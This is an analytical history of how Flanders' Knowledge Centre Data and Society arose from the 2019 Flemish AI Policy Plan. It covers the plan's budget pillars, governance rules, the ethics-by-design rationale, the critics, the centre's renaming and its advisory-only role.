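# The founding of Flanders' Knowledge Centre Data and Society under the 2019 Flemish AI Policy Plan

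## The Flemish AI plan of March 2019 and its three pillars

The Knowledge Centre Data and Society (in Dutch, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) is a publicly funded centre in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. It advises public authorities, companies, researchers and the general public on the legal, ethical and social questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Ghent University and KU Leuven run it together. The Centre originated in the Flemish AI Policy Plan, which the Flemish Government approved on 22 March 2019. Most of the plan's money was for AI research and for companies that wanted to use AI. A smaller part was for training, public information and ethics, and it included the budget line for an ethics centre from which the Centre began.

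### What Flanders can decide about AI

Flanders has more than six million inhabitants and its own parliament and government. Belgium is a federal state made up of overlapping Regions and Communities. The three Regions deal with matters such as the economy and employment, and the three Communities deal with language, culture and education. The Flemish Parliament legislates for both the Flemish Region and the Flemish Community (Belgium.be, *Flemish Community*). Its laws, called decrees, have the same rank as federal laws, whereas in Germany federal law prevails (Flemish Government, *Belgium is a federal state*).

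According to *The Communities and Regions*, a January 2025 information sheet from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the Regions are responsible for general economic policy and aid to companies, and the Communities for nearly all of education. Both can fund research in their own fields. *Science, Technology and Innovation system in Flanders*, from the Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation (EWI), describes scientific research as mainly a Community matter and innovation as almost entirely a Regional one. This makes little practical difference in Flanders, where one government handles both. Competition law, commercial law, company law and social security remain federal, as does, for now, any subject that no law has expressly given to the Regions or Communities.

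The Chamber's overview does not list AI as a separate item. A Flemish minister who wants to act on AI has to use a power that Flanders already holds, and in 2019 the obvious ones were powers to spend on research grants, company subsidies and training. General rules for AI came later from the European Union, which published its AI Act in July 2024. The Act bans some AI practices and puts duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. It applies directly in every member state, so national authorities mainly have to choose supervisors and set penalties. Belgium has given enforcement powers to its telecoms regulator, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). That regulator is a federal body, and *AI laws and regulation in Belgium*, by the law firm CMS, traces its role to the federal government agreement for 2025–2029.

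Flanders can supervise some uses of AI, though hardly AI across the whole economy, so it seems too simple to conclude that it set up an advisory centre because it had no right to set up a regulator. In February 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court held that Regions and Communities may create their own supervisors for the processing of personal data in the matters they govern, and that these supervisors may also check compliance with the general federal rules. The Flemish Government's *Ontwerp van decreet tot wijziging van het decreet van 18 juli 2008*, a February 2024 draft decree on the Flemish data protection supervisor, starts from that ruling. The Flemish Government's *Ontwerp van decreet tot wijziging van het decreet van 27 maart 2009*, a 2025 draft on broadcasting, would make the Flemish media regulator a competent authority under the AI Act, because broadcasting is a Community matter.

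Both drafts were written years after the AI plan, so they are not evidence of what ministers believed in 2019. The best evidence is the plan itself, the Flemish Government's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), a memorandum by Philippe Muyters, then the Flemish minister for innovation. Muyters did not discuss a regulator in it, even to reject one. He was writing a spending plan for innovation, five years before there was an AI Act to enforce, and an advisory centre fits such a plan regardless of what the constitution allows.

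### From benchmark study to approval

Preparing the plan took about a year. In the spring of 2018 EWI hired the consultancy PwC to map AI activity in Flanders, compare the region with countries inside and outside Europe, and recommend what the government might do. PwC used surveys and desk research to examine education, research, start-ups and their financing, established companies and existing policy. EWI ordered a cybersecurity study at the same time, and the administration handled the two subjects in parallel from then on.

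On 10 April 2018, 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. Countries including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland also had their own strategies. Muyters also relied on a 2018 comparison of 41 countries by the consultancy McKinsey. It placed Belgium in the second of four groups, behind only the United States and China, but that group included most of Western Europe. Belgium ranked in the middle on many indicators, and Sweden and Finland in particular did better.

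EWI presented the PwC results at a stakeholder day on 3 July 2018, organised with Agoria, the federation of technology companies. About 130 people attended from government, universities, research institutes and business. After the speeches, they discussed a set of propositions in groups, and EWI collected the results for the next stage. A coordination group with members from the same sectors then drafted a proposal for a Flemish strategy, according to EWI's *Plan van aanpak voor de in 2023 geplande evaluaties* (2022), written to prepare a later review of the AI plan.

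On 21 September 2018, before the strategy was ready, the Flemish Government announced in its yearly policy declaration that about 30 million euros of the extra research and development money for 2019 would go to AI. According to the trade publication Computable, Muyters's outline at this stage covered in-depth research, applications in industry, and a supporting policy that included a think tank on the ethics of AI. He wanted Flanders to serve as a "living lab" where Flemish and foreign applications could be shown to work, and did not expect it to invent everything itself.

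In December 2018 VARIO, the Flemish advisory council for innovation and enterprise, published its advice on the AI agenda. It welcomed the 30 million but wanted the programme to focus mainly on the organisations that would use AI. The European Commission presented its coordinated plan on AI on 7 December. The Commission wanted to connect research centres, test facilities and digital hubs for smaller companies across the EU, and to get member states to invest more in all three.

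The Flemish finance inspectorate gave a favourable opinion on 18 February 2019, the budget agreement followed on 4 March, and the government approved the AI plan on 22 March, together with a cybersecurity plan worth 20 million euros a year. An English summary by Departement EWI dates the AI decision to May 2019, but this must be a mistake, since the memorandum's document number contains the date 22 March and EWI's evaluation plan gives the same date. At the launch, Muyters conceded that Flanders had neither the scale nor the public budgets of the United States or China, but *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence* in The Brussels Times quotes him as saying that it had "top-level research centres in all the important areas of artificial intelligence."

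### The three pillars and their money

Muyters divided the plan into three parts, or pillars, and gave each a yearly sum.

| Pillar | Who runs it | Euros per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research | imec coordinates, EWI manages the budget | 12,185,000 |
| Use by business | VLAIO | 15,000,000 |
| Supporting policy | EWI and VLAIO, each for its own budget lines | 4,815,000 |
| Total | | 32,000,000 |

Imec, which coordinates the research, is a large Flemish research institute for chips and digital technology. It dates from 1984, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The programme has four themes, which Muyters called "challenges":

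- decision support that combines data with expert knowledge and can explain its results
- AI that runs on devices such as phones, drones and factory robots, with less need for distant data centres
- systems in which many independent agents interact and nobody has central control
- AI that can communicate and reason with people in a natural way

The five Flemish universities wrote the research plan with four research centres, including imec, and with industry and employers' organisations. Imec therefore helped design a programme that it coordinates and in which it does research. As partial protection against conflicts of interest, Muyters required later calls for new research to be open to every research group in Flanders and to follow established practice on such conflicts. Outside reviewers from industry and foreign universities would assess the programme every year, and about a tenth of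 the activities would be new each time.

VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and enterprise, runs the business pillar. It uses what Muyters called a funnel. Awareness campaigns reach as many companies as possible, a few thousand a year get coaching or advice, hundreds adopt AI, and tens do their own research. The first steps cover digital technology in general, on the reasoning that a company without usable data has no use for AI yet. Of the 15 million euros, 3 million was for awareness, coaching and help with adoption through organisations already under contract to VLAIO. About 6 million was for building expertise in particular sectors, 4 million for research and development projects, and 2 million for a call in which university colleges would develop knowledge for smaller companies, especially in health care.

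Supporting policy was the smallest and most varied pillar. Three million euros was for digital skills, split equally between three groups: students and doctoral researchers, secondary schools, and people already at work. The rest had to cover the ethics centre, science communication, a website and other outreach, and a free online course. Muyters hoped to give 100,000 people in Flanders a basic knowledge of AI within three years, following the example of a successful Finnish course. This pillar had no single manager comparable to imec or VLAIO, and Muyters left the details for later. EWI controlled 2.4 million euros, including the line for the ethics centre, and the other 2.415 million was in the Hermes fund, from which VLAIO finances its support.

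The three sums come to exactly 32 million euros, the yearly figure that EWI and the press have used since, but the Flemish Government's memorandum reallocates only 30 million. The 2019 budget contained a provision of 60 million euros for AI, cybersecurity and personalised medicine, of which 30 million was for AI. The Flemish Government's *Besluit van de Vlaamse Regering houdende de herverdeling van begrotingsartikelen* (2019) distributes this 30 million, with 14.585 million going to EWI and 15.415 million to the Hermes fund. EWI's share matches the list of planned spending to the euro. The Hermes fund's share is 2 million short, which is the amount of the call for university colleges, and the other items add up to 15.415 million. Muyters gave no reason for the difference, so it is unclear whether the call had another source of money or someone left it out of the table.

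Every yearly budget was meant to follow this division. By 2024 the plan's budget had grown modestly to 35 million euros, according to the OECD, while AI projects received another 118.5 million outside the plan, through the ordinary Flemish funding channels.

### The rules for running it

Muyters's first governance rule was that the plan would create no new legal structures. Government, research institutions and companies had to run the programme together through existing organisations, and any party with relevant expertise could take part. Money had to flow as far as possible through existing schemes, open calls and tenders. In the business pillar, VLAIO kept its usual forms of support and reserved extra money in them for AI. *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, also describes this arrangement. Such rules save time and spare the government the work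 of winding up an institution if priorities change, but they also require an existing organisation to host any new activity.

Muyters placed a steering group, led by VLAIO and EWI, above the three pillars to assess the programme and adjust it where necessary. He limited it to 12 members so that it could take decisions. The members were to come from business and research and represent existing consultative bodies. He mentioned no seats for civil society or citizens' organisations, although the plan had a pillar for the wider public. The government appointed the group in a separate decision in June 2019, and by 2022 it was meeting four times a year. Most initiatives under supporting policy, including the Centre, also had their own steering group by then.

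Projects that might have military as well as civilian uses had to go to VLAIO's existing committee on ethics and strategy. The other checks mostly covered progress and spending, through a report to the government by 1 January 2020 and yearly reports to the committee that decides on Hermes fund grants. The plan did not provide for an external evaluation of the whole. EWI staff asked for one themselves in 2021, according to Departement EWI's evaluation plan. Departement EWI's *STI in Flanders* (2024) announced the department's merger with the department for work and social economy for 1 January 2025, and the OECD names the combined department as the one in charge of the AI plan.

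The plan allowed no new legal bodies, so the obvious way for Muyters to found the new ethics centre he wanted was to place it with existing institutions.

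## Why the government included law and ethics

In a single paragraph of the Flemish Government's 25-page memorandum, Muyters explained why ethics and law mattered in an AI plan. The paragraph follows a longer passage on the economy, in which he argued that AI would change more jobs than it eliminated, but that companies, workers and countries would benefit unevenly. He cited a McKinsey model in which automation gave Belgium a net 40,000 extra jobs by 2030, but fewer if companies and workers were slow to adapt. He concluded that the government had to guide the change actively.

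New technologies, he continued, always raise ethical and legal questions, and the worries are often justified. But he objected that people tended to get stuck on possible harms and lose sight of how AI could help with existing social problems, for instance in health care. He wanted the discussion to happen earlier, while engineers are still designing a system. He called this "ethics by design", a term he took from the literature and from a report by Cédric Villani, who had drawn up an AI programme for the French president.

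### Ethics at the design stage

Muyters seems to have expected early discussion to lead to fewer harmful systems and fewer unproductive debates. Achieving the first does not always achieve the second, because a serious discussion at the design stage may well raise more objections, some of which may have no technical solution.

His only example, a recruitment tool at Amazon with discriminatory results, illustrates the difficulty. He did not describe the case, which Reuters had reported in October 2018. Amazon's engineers had built an experimental program to score job applicants and trained it on ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men. The program came to favour men and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". The engineers corrected it for such terms but could not rule out other forms of discrimination, and Amazon gave up the project.

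The bias came from the training data, so Muyters had reason to want people to look for such problems early. But redesigning the tool did not fix it well enough to keep, and somebody had to decide to drop it. Muyters did not discuss who should make such decisions in Flanders, or on what grounds.

Flemish scientists had called for ethics at the design stage before Muyters did. Steels, Berendt and colleagues made the case in *Artificiële intelligentie* (2017), a report for the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium that EWI lists among the three documents behind the AI plan. They thought reports about the dangers of AI were exaggerated and suspected that the real risks were not the ones people stressed most, but they still wanted careful thought about ethics to be part of designing a system, not only something for afterwards. They also recommended a code of conduct, in line with a European declaration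 drawn up in Barcelona, with an emphasis on caution, reliability, accountability, transparency, limits to autonomy and the preservation of human knowledge. Muyters adopted the idea about design, but his plan contains no code of conduct and no general limit on what a system may decide by itself.

Muyters wanted people to stop seeing AI as something that simply happens to them. Supporting policy was to cover the legal, ethical, democratic and socio-economic aspects of AI, together with "correct yet ambitious" outreach to the population. This was meant to make new technology seem less "exogenous", or imposed from outside, and more "endogenous", a development to which Flemish "actors" could contribute. It is unclear whether "actors" meant citizens or mainly companies and institutions. The measures for the general public mostly provided information, and Muyters set up no procedure for citizens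 to object to a system or help change one.

### Public support and a European alternative

Hilde Crevits, a Christian Democrat who succeeded Muyters as innovation minister, made a different argument when she opened the Centre in December 2019. According to Computable, she said that scientific and technological developments drive social progress but also require deep ethical reflection and frameworks for judging them. She said these frameworks would widen public support for digitalisation and AI, and let Flanders, Belgium and Europe set themselves apart from the world's great powers.

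Her first point is a prediction about public opinion, and she offered no evidence for it in the remarks that Computable printed. It is plausible, since people may accept a technology more readily if someone independent has examined it. But this presumably works only if the examination can reach an unfavourable conclusion, because a framework that approves everything gives people no reason for confidence.

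Her second point was already common in European policy. The countries that signed the April 2018 declaration on AI had promised to invest more in responsible and ethical AI. Muyters described the European Commission's coordinated plan, *Gecoördineerd plan inzake kunstmatige intelligentie* (2018), as a plan for ethical, human-centred AI "made in Europe" that could set Europe apart in the world. According to EWI, the EU wants an alternative to the market-driven AI of the United States and the state-directed AI of China, and the Flemish plan follows the EU's approach.

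"Human-centric AI" can be a principle of putting people's interests first even when that takes more money or time, or a selling point that is worth having for as long as customers and citizens prefer it. Muyters never defined the term. Both ministers mentioned the competitive advantage, but neither discussed the extra money or time involved or explained what Flanders should do if an ethical rule made its companies slower than their competitors.

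### Ethics and the needs of users

In its advice, VARIO also considered whom the programme was for. The council had started work on the subject on its own initiative early in 2018. Its delegation met Villani in Paris, and visited Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Muyters. The council sent him the advice on 3 December.

According to VARIO's 2018 annual report, *Jaarverslag 2018*, the council supported the minister's positive emphasis on opportunities and his attention to the social, ethical and legal dimensions of AI. Its reservation was about balance, as it wanted the programme to focus on the "demand side", its term for users in companies, public authorities and non-profit organisations. It asked for accessible measures for companies at every stage of development and enough money to retrain people already in work. The council saw its main recommendation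 reflected in the plan, which gave its largest share to business.

VARIO approved of the work on ethics and law but did not make it a priority. In its summary, it proposed nothing of its own on either subject and did not mention public trust. The full advice seems to have covered more. The *Automating Society Report 2020*, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, credits VARIO with the only discussion of AI's risks in the policy debate, but describes its overview as limited and without concrete solutions. AlgorithmWatch dates the advice to 2019 but presumably means the same document.

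When an employer uses a program to score job applicants, the applicants are not part of VARIO's "demand side" and may not even know the program exists. Legal and ethical advice for users would help the employer run it properly. The applicants would benefit if the employer followed that advice, but they might also want someone to ask whether the employer should use the program at all.

### Ethics elsewhere in the plan

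The research pillar treated ethics as a technical problem. Its first theme, "Data Science: Hybrid, Automated, Trusted, and Actionable", covered decision support. Muyters wrote that, besides data and expert knowledge, decision-makers have to deal with many rules on safety, ethics and privacy. The new systems were to give guarantees on all three. A person had to remain part of the decision, and the systems had to respect privacy and the right to fair treatment under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In the theme on systems with many independent agents, designers had to be able to understand and steer the systems they made.

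This is ethics by design in a form that engineers can work on. However, a theme's budget would depend partly on its results on Muyters's provisional indicators for the research programme. These counted outside funding, industrial partnerships, start-ups, publications, follow-up projects, demonstrations and researchers who moved to Flemish industry. None of them measured fairness, privacy or the quality of explanations.

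Military questions were referred to a VLAIO committee because of a separate policy change. A Flemish circular of 1994 restricted public support for research with possible military uses. In February 2018 Muyters asked VARIO whether it needed updating. VARIO answered that the rules were unclear, that officials often applied them too strictly, and that neighbouring countries had nothing similar. It wanted to replace them. Under its proposal, projects with mainly civilian uses would qualify for support without further conditions, while projects with both civilian and military uses would first go to an ethics committee. The government approved a new approach based on this advice in July 2018, and took note of the committee's membership in December.

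Ethical review was therefore introduced as part of a relaxation of the rules. The reviewing committee could still advise against a project, but the committee that decides on Hermes fund grants would have the final word. Muyters did not require a similar review for civilian AI projects, though the Amazon tool he cited as a warning was civilian.

### Whether ethics may also limit AI

The clearest contemporary objection to this approach came from Rinie van Est of the Rathenau Institute, which informs the Dutch parliament about the effects of technology. The Flemish academy had invited him and two other experts to examine digital innovation in Flanders during 2019. His essay in *Societal values in digital innovation* (2020), by Rabaey, van Est and colleagues, drew on discussions with companies, schools, public bodies and civic groups. He acknowledged that a proper answer would need far more research.

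Van Est recounted an exchange in the Flemish Parliament on 22 May 2019. Andries Gryffroy, a member of Muyters's party, said he was an engineer and believed in technology. He asked how the government should promote AI and also respond to its more negative side. Muyters listed three roles for the government, none of which involves setting limits: investor in research, stimulator and facilitator, and awareness-raiser and trainer.

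Van Est thought the government was treating informing people, training them and dealing adequately with ethics as conditions to satisfy so that technology and business could move ahead. He asked whether ethics had become "an appendix or necessary evil" that made digital innovation politically acceptable. He wanted people to settle what they value first and then use technology and the economy as means. He conceded to Muyters that ecological, social and ethical considerations can limit technology and economic activity, but he objected to seeing this as a threat because he thought innovation should start with the choice between values.

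He found examples of the alternative in Belgium. In 2018 the federal parliament declared that the country must never use "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human control, although research on them remained possible. He also cited the Crossroads Bank for Social Security, which coordinates the exchange of data between social security bodies. Frank Robben, who helped to set it up, explained that the partners had first agreed on what was desirable and what was not. This too was ethics by design, and it led the partners to do without a product. The Crossroads Bank has no app because nobody wanted to leave identification to a technology giant such as Apple.

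ALLEA, the European federation of academies, asked in 2019 whether Europe was placing human dignity too far above economic growth. If Europe lost its technological advantage, living standards might fall, and it might have less political power to protect its standards. On this argument, limits that slow adoption too much could eventually weaken the values they were meant to defend. Van Est called the question good in principle, but feared that at worst it would revive the belief that technical progress automatically brings social progress.

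AlgorithmWatch criticised the memorandum more harshly, and not always fairly. It complained that Muyters questioned the validity of ethical concerns in the same sentence in which he raised them, but he had said they were often justified before complaining about one-sided debate. AlgorithmWatch had a stronger case when it noted that he wrote little about the possible harms and implied that attention during design would deal with them. It also criticised the Centre's small budget of 750,000 euros, a little over 2 per cent of the plan's total, and the lack of funding there for research on social and ethical questions. It wanted transparent systems under democratic oversight.

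The Flemish public employment service, VDAB, was already working on the kind of systems that worried these critics. One model used personal files and click data to estimate whether a jobseeker would still be unemployed after six months. Another predicted which jobseekers would soon look for work less actively. VDAB hoped that early help would reduce the need for sanctions, and its director expected vulnerable people to benefit. Members of the Flemish Parliament raised questions about the lack of transparency and the risk of discrimination.

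Muyters and his critics could have agreed that VDAB should check such models for bias before using them. Their disagreement is over systems that work as intended but that people still have good reason to reject. It is hard to see what an ethics adviser should recommend in such cases if the purpose of ethics is to help organisations adopt AI. For ethics to limit AI as well, someone needs the authority to stop a project.

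Some legal supervisors in Belgium could ban a project, while an advisory centre could only recommend a ban. The Federal Police began testing face recognition at Brussels Airport in early 2017 and stopped the test in March because of false alarms. The supervisory body for police information later found that the system was still taking images of all passengers. The police had not assessed the privacy risks or informed the supervisory body, though the law required both. AlgorithmWatch reports that the body responded by temporarily banning the project.

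## From an ethics centre to the Knowledge Centre Data and Society

Muyters created the centre in two sentences of the Flemish Government's memorandum. He called it a "Kenniscentrum Ethiek" (ethics knowledge centre) and wanted it to serve the government, business, civil society organisations, education and research, and citizens.

He gave it two tasks. It would follow, on its own initiative, international trends in the ethical handling of AI in sectors such as biotechnology, mechanical engineering and the food industry. It would also give well-founded expert advice on policy questions and problems that came up as people in Flanders used AI.

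The tasks fit together reasonably well. For instance, an adviser who has followed a foreign dispute over software that scores job applicants can answer more quickly when a Flemish employer wants to buy such software. The tasks fit less well with ethics by design, Muyters's reason for wanting ethics in the plan. Someone who watches trends and answers questions about AI in use is not present while engineers design a system, and Muyters did not explain how the centre would get involved that early.

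He also did not say who would run the centre, who could put questions to it or whether it would publish its answers. He wrote only that the usual decision procedures would apply when the government spent the money.

### What 750,000 euros could pay for

Muyters set aside 750,000 euros a year for the centre, which he called an ethics "knowledge institution" in the passage on its budget.

| Budget line under supporting policy | Euros per year | Share of the pillar |
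|---|---|---|
| Digital skills of students and doctoral researchers | 1,000,000 | 20.8% |
| Digital skills in secondary schools | 1,000,000 | 20.8% |
| Digital skills of people already at work | 1,000,000 | 20.8% |
| Ethics centre | 750,000 | 15.6% |
| Science communication | 500,000 | 10.4% |
| Website, prizes and other outreach | 415,000 | 8.6% |
| Online course for the general public | 150,000 | 3.1% |

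The ethics centre got about 16 per cent of the smallest pillar's budget and 2.3 per cent of the plan's 32 million euros, while the research programme got sixteen times as much as the centre.

The centre's budget was still five times that of the online course, which was supposed to reach 100,000 people in three years. But this comparison overstates how well funded the centre was, because a course costs little more for each extra participant, while every new request for advice takes up an expert's time. On the rough assumption that a researcher costs about 75,000 euros a year, the whole budget would pay for ten people and leave nothing for events or publications. Ten people can do useful work, but they could hardly examine individual AI systems across the Flemish economy.

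The Centre's funding did not grow with the plan. A 2023 budget list from EWI still gives it 750,000 euros, which paid for less work than in 2019 because prices had risen considerably. The list gives slightly more to the Orpheus Institute in Ghent, which does artistic research on music-making, and 1.166 million to the Flemish academy of sciences and arts. Such institutions may have other income, so the list does not show how large they are.

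### Three university groups

Since the plan allowed no new legal structures, existing organisations had to take on the job. According to VUB TechTransfer, the technology transfer office of Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Centre consists of three existing research groups: imec-SMIT at VUB, imec-MICT at Ghent University, and the Centre for IT and IP Law at KU Leuven.

SMIT (Studies on Media, Innovation and Technology) is a social science group. Its recent b2match profile for potential research partners, *IMEC-SMIT, Vrije Universiteit Brussel*, lists human-centred design, trust in AI, explainability and stakeholder involvement among its specialities. The group's profile may have been somewhat different in 2019, but an adviser needs this kind of expertise to find out how a system affects the people who have to work with it.

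The Ghent group, whose initials stand for Media, Innovation and Communication Technologies, also comes from the social sciences and studies how people adopt and use digital technology. The Leuven centre belongs to the law faculty and brought specialists in information technology and intellectual property law. They could explain, for example, what the General Data Protection Regulation requires of a company that wants to train a system on its customers' data.

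None of the three is a philosophy or ethics department, which is a little surprising for a body that began as an ethics centre. Their researchers do work on ethics, though often from a practical angle. SMIT's staff profile *Pieter Duysburgh* describes the Centre's operational lead as a sociologist and journalist by training who helps organisations build ethics into how they manage AI projects. An employer with a biased recruitment tool may well get more from such help, and from a lawyer, than from a moral philosopher. These disciplines may not be enough when a system works as intended but people still disagree about whether anyone should use it.

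Two of the groups also have ties to imec, the institute that coordinates the plan's research pillar. A group without such ties might have found it easier to criticise imec's research programme. The ties don't prove that the Centre would be lenient, however, and nobody seems to have asked it to review the programme.

It is unclear how the government chose these three groups. Muyters's rules favoured open calls and tenders, and Flanders' two other universities, in Antwerp and Hasselt, helped write the research plan. Departement EWI gives the document number of the government decision that appointed the steering group for the whole AI plan, but cites no such decision when it describes the Centre. Some agreement presumably exists, because the department pays the Centre a yearly subsidy. Neither the agreement nor any division of the money or work between the three universities seems to be public.

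### A new minister and a new name

Flanders held elections in May 2019, two months after the government had approved the AI plan, and Crevits took over from Muyters in October. On 8 November she submitted to parliament the Flemish Government's *Beleidsnota 2019-2024*, a policy note on her plans for the economy, science and innovation over the next five years. By then the Centre already had its new name and its three universities. Both must have been settled between late March and early November, but it is uncertain whether this was under Muyters or Crevits.

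The policy note has two sentences about the Centre. Crevits wrote that the government was building it up "to shed light on the ethical aspects", and that companies, public authorities and politicians could call on its expertise. They appear in a chapter on successful enterprise in the digital society, right after a plan for "Digital Experience Labs" where companies and public bodies could experiment with AI.

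In November 2019 the minister still described a centre for ethics, although its name no longer contained the word "ethics". She also named fewer users than Muyters had, leaving out citizens, schools and civil society organisations. She may have done so only for brevity, since citizens and civil society were listed again when the Centre opened the following month, though schools were not.

Computable reported that Crevits opened the Centre and that it was based on the campus of Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The exact day in December is uncertain. *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, gives only the starting year, 2019. It is also unclear who led the Centre at first, as Duysburgh's profile gives no starting date for the role of operational lead.

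VUB TechTransfer names one person, VUB professor Hugo Thienpont, as a member of a steering committee of senior people from research and business. It links this committee to the third pillar, but the description matches the steering group for the whole plan. If that is the group it means, a professor from the university that hosts the Centre was also in the group overseeing the plan that funds it. Such overlaps are probably hard to avoid in a region with five universities.

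Neither Crevits's policy note nor Computable's report of the opening explains the change of name. The simplest explanation is that "ethics" no longer described what the three groups did, since one consists of lawyers and the other two study how technology and society affect each other. Somebody may also have thought that "ethics" would put companies off, or that "data" would attract organisations that did not yet think of their software as AI. These are guesses, though the choice of partners supports at least the first.

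### A wider job for the same money

According to Computable, the Centre would collect and share knowledge about the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI and other technology that relies on data. It would turn the three groups' research into accessible, practical reports, guidelines and toolkits for business, policymakers, civil society and the public.

Muyters had described a centre that watched developments and answered questions. The new plan was to make things that people could use without asking a question first, which brings the Centre closer to ethics by design, since a company can work through a toolkit before it has built or bought anything. Departement EWI's 2022 description goes further. It says that the Centre and companies develop guidelines together to prevent unwanted effects while the companies are still developing or introducing a system. Departement EWI's English summary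 of the AI plan gives the example of systematic disadvantage to one group of people, which was the problem with Amazon's recruitment tool.

The approach also suited the budget. Other funds had already paid for much of the research, and the Centre had to make it usable. But the approach depends on what the groups have already studied. If a Flemish hospital has a question that none of them has worked on, the budget of 750,000 euros leaves little money for a new study.

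The Centre would work through umbrella organisations to reach more people than its own staff could meet. VUB TechTransfer mentions up-to-date knowledge, guidelines and "teach the teacher" programmes, which these organisations could pass on to their members through existing channels. This is a sensible way for a small team to reach thousands of companies, but it works less well for people whom no organisation represents, such as most job applicants. A business federation is also likely to pass on what its members find useful. Departement EWI mentions only business federations as partners here, although trade unions and patients' associations could also reach their own members.

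Departement EWI also lists policy recommendations for the government, regular consultations, work on privacy and data protection, and a yearly survey of how far citizens accept and trust AI. Its descriptions date from after the opening, so some of these activities may have been added later. The policy advice continued the second of Muyters's tasks, but the survey was new and made it possible to check Crevits's claim that ethical frameworks would widen public support. However, a rise in trust would be good news only if the systems were trustworthy, and a fall might mean that people had become better informed.

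The subject had widened since the March text to include law, data and society. Muyters had mentioned only ethics when he described the centre's work on trends, although his "policy questions" could include legal ones and he wanted the pillar as a whole to deal with law. Including data allowed for cases that involve no AI, such as two public bodies that want to link their files on the same families and may need advice on privacy and fairness. "Society" was broad enough to cover effects on work, on particular groups and on public trust.

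Computable, VUB TechTransfer and Departement EWI do not mention the "democratic" aspects of AI by name in their descriptions of the Centre, though Muyters had also assigned these to the pillar. His trend-watching task is also hard to find in them, but some of it seems to have survived in another form. CPDP's *Sultan Erdogan*, a recent speaker profile from a conference on privacy and data protection, lists monitoring Flemish, Belgian and European policy and legislation among the Centre's activities. That is narrower than watching worldwide trends in ethics, and probably more useful to a Flemish company now that the EU has an AI Act.

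The stated purpose had changed as well. VUB TechTransfer describes it as enabling companies, policymakers, regulators and citizens to get "the greatest social and/or economic benefits of AI", through uses that are socially responsible, ethical and lawful. The "and/or" leaves open which benefit should count for more when the two conflict, as when a hiring system saves an employer money but treats applicants badly. The new purpose also presupposes that organisations will use AI, which Muyters's two tasks did not. However, because uses must be socially responsible, the Centre can still advise against a particular one.

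The budget stayed at 750,000 euros a year as the remit widened. Muyters had listed that sum for ethics alone, while Departement EWI's English summary lists it for "ethical legal and societal aspects".

### Advice without powers

The Centre has no known power to inspect an AI system, approve it before use or punish anyone for misusing it. Muyters gave it none in March 2019, and he wrote only "not applicable" under the memorandum's standard heading on the quality of legislation. The Flemish Government decree accompanying the plan moved money between budget lines. In Crevits's policy note and Departement EWI's later descriptions, the Centre's tasks are limited to advice, information and consultation.

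The OECD database accurately classes the Centre as "non-binding". It also files the Centre under public awareness and communications campaigns, a label that is too narrow because it doesn't cover making recommendations to a minister. VUB TechTransfer's description lists regulators among the people the Centre is supposed to help.

The Centre is a subsidised collaboration between university groups, which would have made it difficult to give it such powers. ECOOM's *General data about Kenniscentrum Data en Maatschappij*, an entry in a registry of Flemish organisations, lists it simply as a "facility". The Centre would have needed a legal basis to enter a company's premises or impose a fine, and the government would have had to explain why university researchers should police companies that their own departments may want to do research with.

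Lacking powers can also help an adviser. A company that suspects its software discriminates may be more willing to show it to researchers who cannot fine it, and the Centre can learn from such cases and warn others. But the Centre sees only what people choose to show it. Organisations that worry about their systems will tend to come forward, while those that are unconcerned or have something to hide can stay away.

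Public authorities have the same freedom. Neither the memorandum nor the policy note requires the Flemish employment service to consult the Centre before it introduces a model that predicts who will stay unemployed, or requires a minister to follow or even answer the Centre's recommendations. Muyters did not guarantee that the Centre could publish advice the government disliked. The universities' academic freedom probably gives the Centre some protection, but it depends on a yearly subsidy from a department it may have to criticise.

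A jobseeker who thinks such a model has treated her unfairly can read the Centre's guides, but Crevits's policy note mentions requests only from companies, public authorities and politicians. If the Centre did look at her case and agreed with her, it could recommend a change. She would have to go to a court or a supervisory authority with legal powers to force one.

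## What later evidence says about the founding design

Muyters gave law and ethics their own pillar, let the Centre advise but not enforce, and set broad goals with hardly any targets. By late 2026 there is some evidence on how each choice has worked out, though less than one might hope after seven years.

Much of the later evidence comes from a single review, *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie*, in which Van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues (2023) evaluated the AI plan for EWI on behalf of the consultancy Technopolis. The review concentrated on the research pillar and its links with the other two pillars, business and supporting policy, which it covered less fully. According to Departement EWI, EWI and VLAIO had agreed on this focus in March 2022 because research was the most advanced pillar. For supporting policy, the department wanted only an account of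 how the initiatives were linked to the plan and contributed to it, not a separate assessment of each one. The evaluation therefore could not establish whether the Centre gives good advice or whether anyone follows it.

Van der Graaf and colleagues found progress towards the goals of supporting policy. They credited it to the Centre, to the Flemish AI Academy (VAIA), which trains researchers and professionals, and to a public participation programme called "amai!". Interviewees were positive about all three. But the evaluators could not say whether citizens had become more aware of AI or professionals knew more about it, and placed that question outside their remit. Greater awareness and knowledge were two of the pillar's main goals, so "progress" seems to mean mainly that the organisations were doing their planned work.

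### A pillar of its own

A separate pillar protects the funding for ethics. If Muyters had put ethics inside the research programme, it would have competed with engineering for money under indicators that counted publications and start-ups. A separate centre can also take questions unrelated to any research project from a hospital or a town council.

The protection seems to have worked. *AI Regulatory Sandbox in Vlaanderen*, a discussion paper for EWI (Verschaeren, Scheere and Voorthuijzen, 2023), reports that the Centre's yearly budget was still about the same in October 2023. Since 2021 the Centre had received the money under a covenant, a formal agreement with the Flemish government.

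The drawback is that the Centre is distant from the people who build and buy AI systems, which matters a great deal if the aim is ethics by design. Van der Graaf and colleagues found that the supporting policy pillar seemed to interact little with the others. The strongest link they found was VAIA's doctoral school, because some of the people working there also worked in the research programme. The Centre worked with researchers "where necessary", and its contact with the business pillar appeared limited.

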